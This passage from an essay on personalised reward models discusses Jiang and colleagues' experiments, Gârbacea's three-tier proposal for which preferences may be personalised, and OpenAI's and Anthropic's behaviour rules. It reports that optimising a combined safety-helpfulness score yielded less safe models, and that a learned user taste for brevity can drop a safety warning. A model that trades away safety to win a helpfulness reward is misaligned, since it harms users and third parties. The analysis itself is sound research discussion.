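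Jiang and colleagues also used the score to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older language model with little safety training, for five settings, such as game development and a public prosecutor's office. They multiplied the safety score by a helpfulness score. With one of their two training methods, the resulting models were less safe in all five settings than models trained with the safety judgements of plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the game developer, the new model's safety score was 0.80, compared with 0.87. The new models still had higher combined scores because they were much more helpful, so a better combined score doesn't guarantee a safer model. With the other method, safety was about equal.

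The helpfulness score in these experiments was the same for all users. A developer who replaced it with a personal score would have to keep that score positive, because multiplying a negative score by the safety score favours the less safe of two equally disliked drafts. If both drafts have a personal score of −1, the one with a safety score of 0.05 gets −0.05 and ranks above the one with a safety score of 0.98, which gets −0.98.

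### Who sets the bounds?

Every one of these remedies requires somebody to decide what counts as a failure and which tastes a user may indulge. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper, proposes three tiers:

- **Free to personalise:** style, tone, length, format and level of expertise.
- **Personalise with safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations. Users should be able to see and correct what the system has inferred about them, and the system should avoid reinforcing harmful patterns.
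- **The same for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people.

The tiers separate behaviours that mainly affect the user from those with effects beyond the user's preferences, such as harm to others. The tenant's lie to the landlord therefore belongs in the third tier, even if the tenant would like the answer that suggests it.

The tiers are harder to apply to a reward model than to a list of topics. Ben's taste for short answers belongs in the first tier, but it can lead to an answer that omits the warning about ammonia, which belongs in the third. Developers therefore have to check what the selected answer contains, as well as approve the kinds of preference the reward model may learn.

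OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also separates fixed, root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. In an overview, OpenAI describes most of the document as such defaults, which leave users and developers free to customise the model within platform-level rules. According to UCSF's web page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to a December 2025 version of the spec, lower levels of authority can't override the root and system levels.

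Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude sets "hard constraints" that rule out some especially high-stakes behaviours, but it mostly explains principles, because rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. Re-ranking can do more harm where the model uses its judgement, because the model's drafts are more likely to differ there.

Both companies' rules are about how the language model should behave, while a personalised reward model scores answers the language model has already drafted. A user who ranks thirty pairs of answers may cause warnings to be left out without realising it, unlike a user who asks a chatbot to omit them. One way to extend OpenAI's approach would be to let preferences inferred from rankings change only what the user could have changed by asking.

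People reasonably disagree about where the bounds should be, and a fixed bound may impose the developer's view. Gârbacea's own argument against shared reward models supports this objection. It uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to argue that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. A universal tier also has to settle conflicts between people's values, so it can't be neutral either. Jiang and colleagues go further and describe safety itself as dependent on culture, law and the organisation using the model. The developer may also have its own interests. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Claude's constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users' interests, although the article credits Anthropic with being open about this.

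Gârbacea replies that the bounds can be legitimate if they come from an open process that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. This is reasonable in principle, but Gârbacea doesn't specify who would take part or who would rule on challenges. Mu and colleagues also leave the design of the policy outside their work, and assume that the relevant people have already agreed on one.

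Part of the disagreement also disappears if each service can set its own bounds and apply them to all its users. A film studio and a school could write different rules about violence, and neither would have to let an individual's ranked pairs change them. The studio or school would still have a great deal of power over its users, so it is important that they can challenge its rules.

The objection is weakest for facts and for harm to other people. Mixing bleach and ammonia gives off toxic gas, whatever anyone's values are. And if the tenant could remove the rule against helping to deceive the landlord, that choice would harm the landlord, who had no say in it. A process for contesting the bounds would therefore have to include people who never use the system but are affected by its answers.
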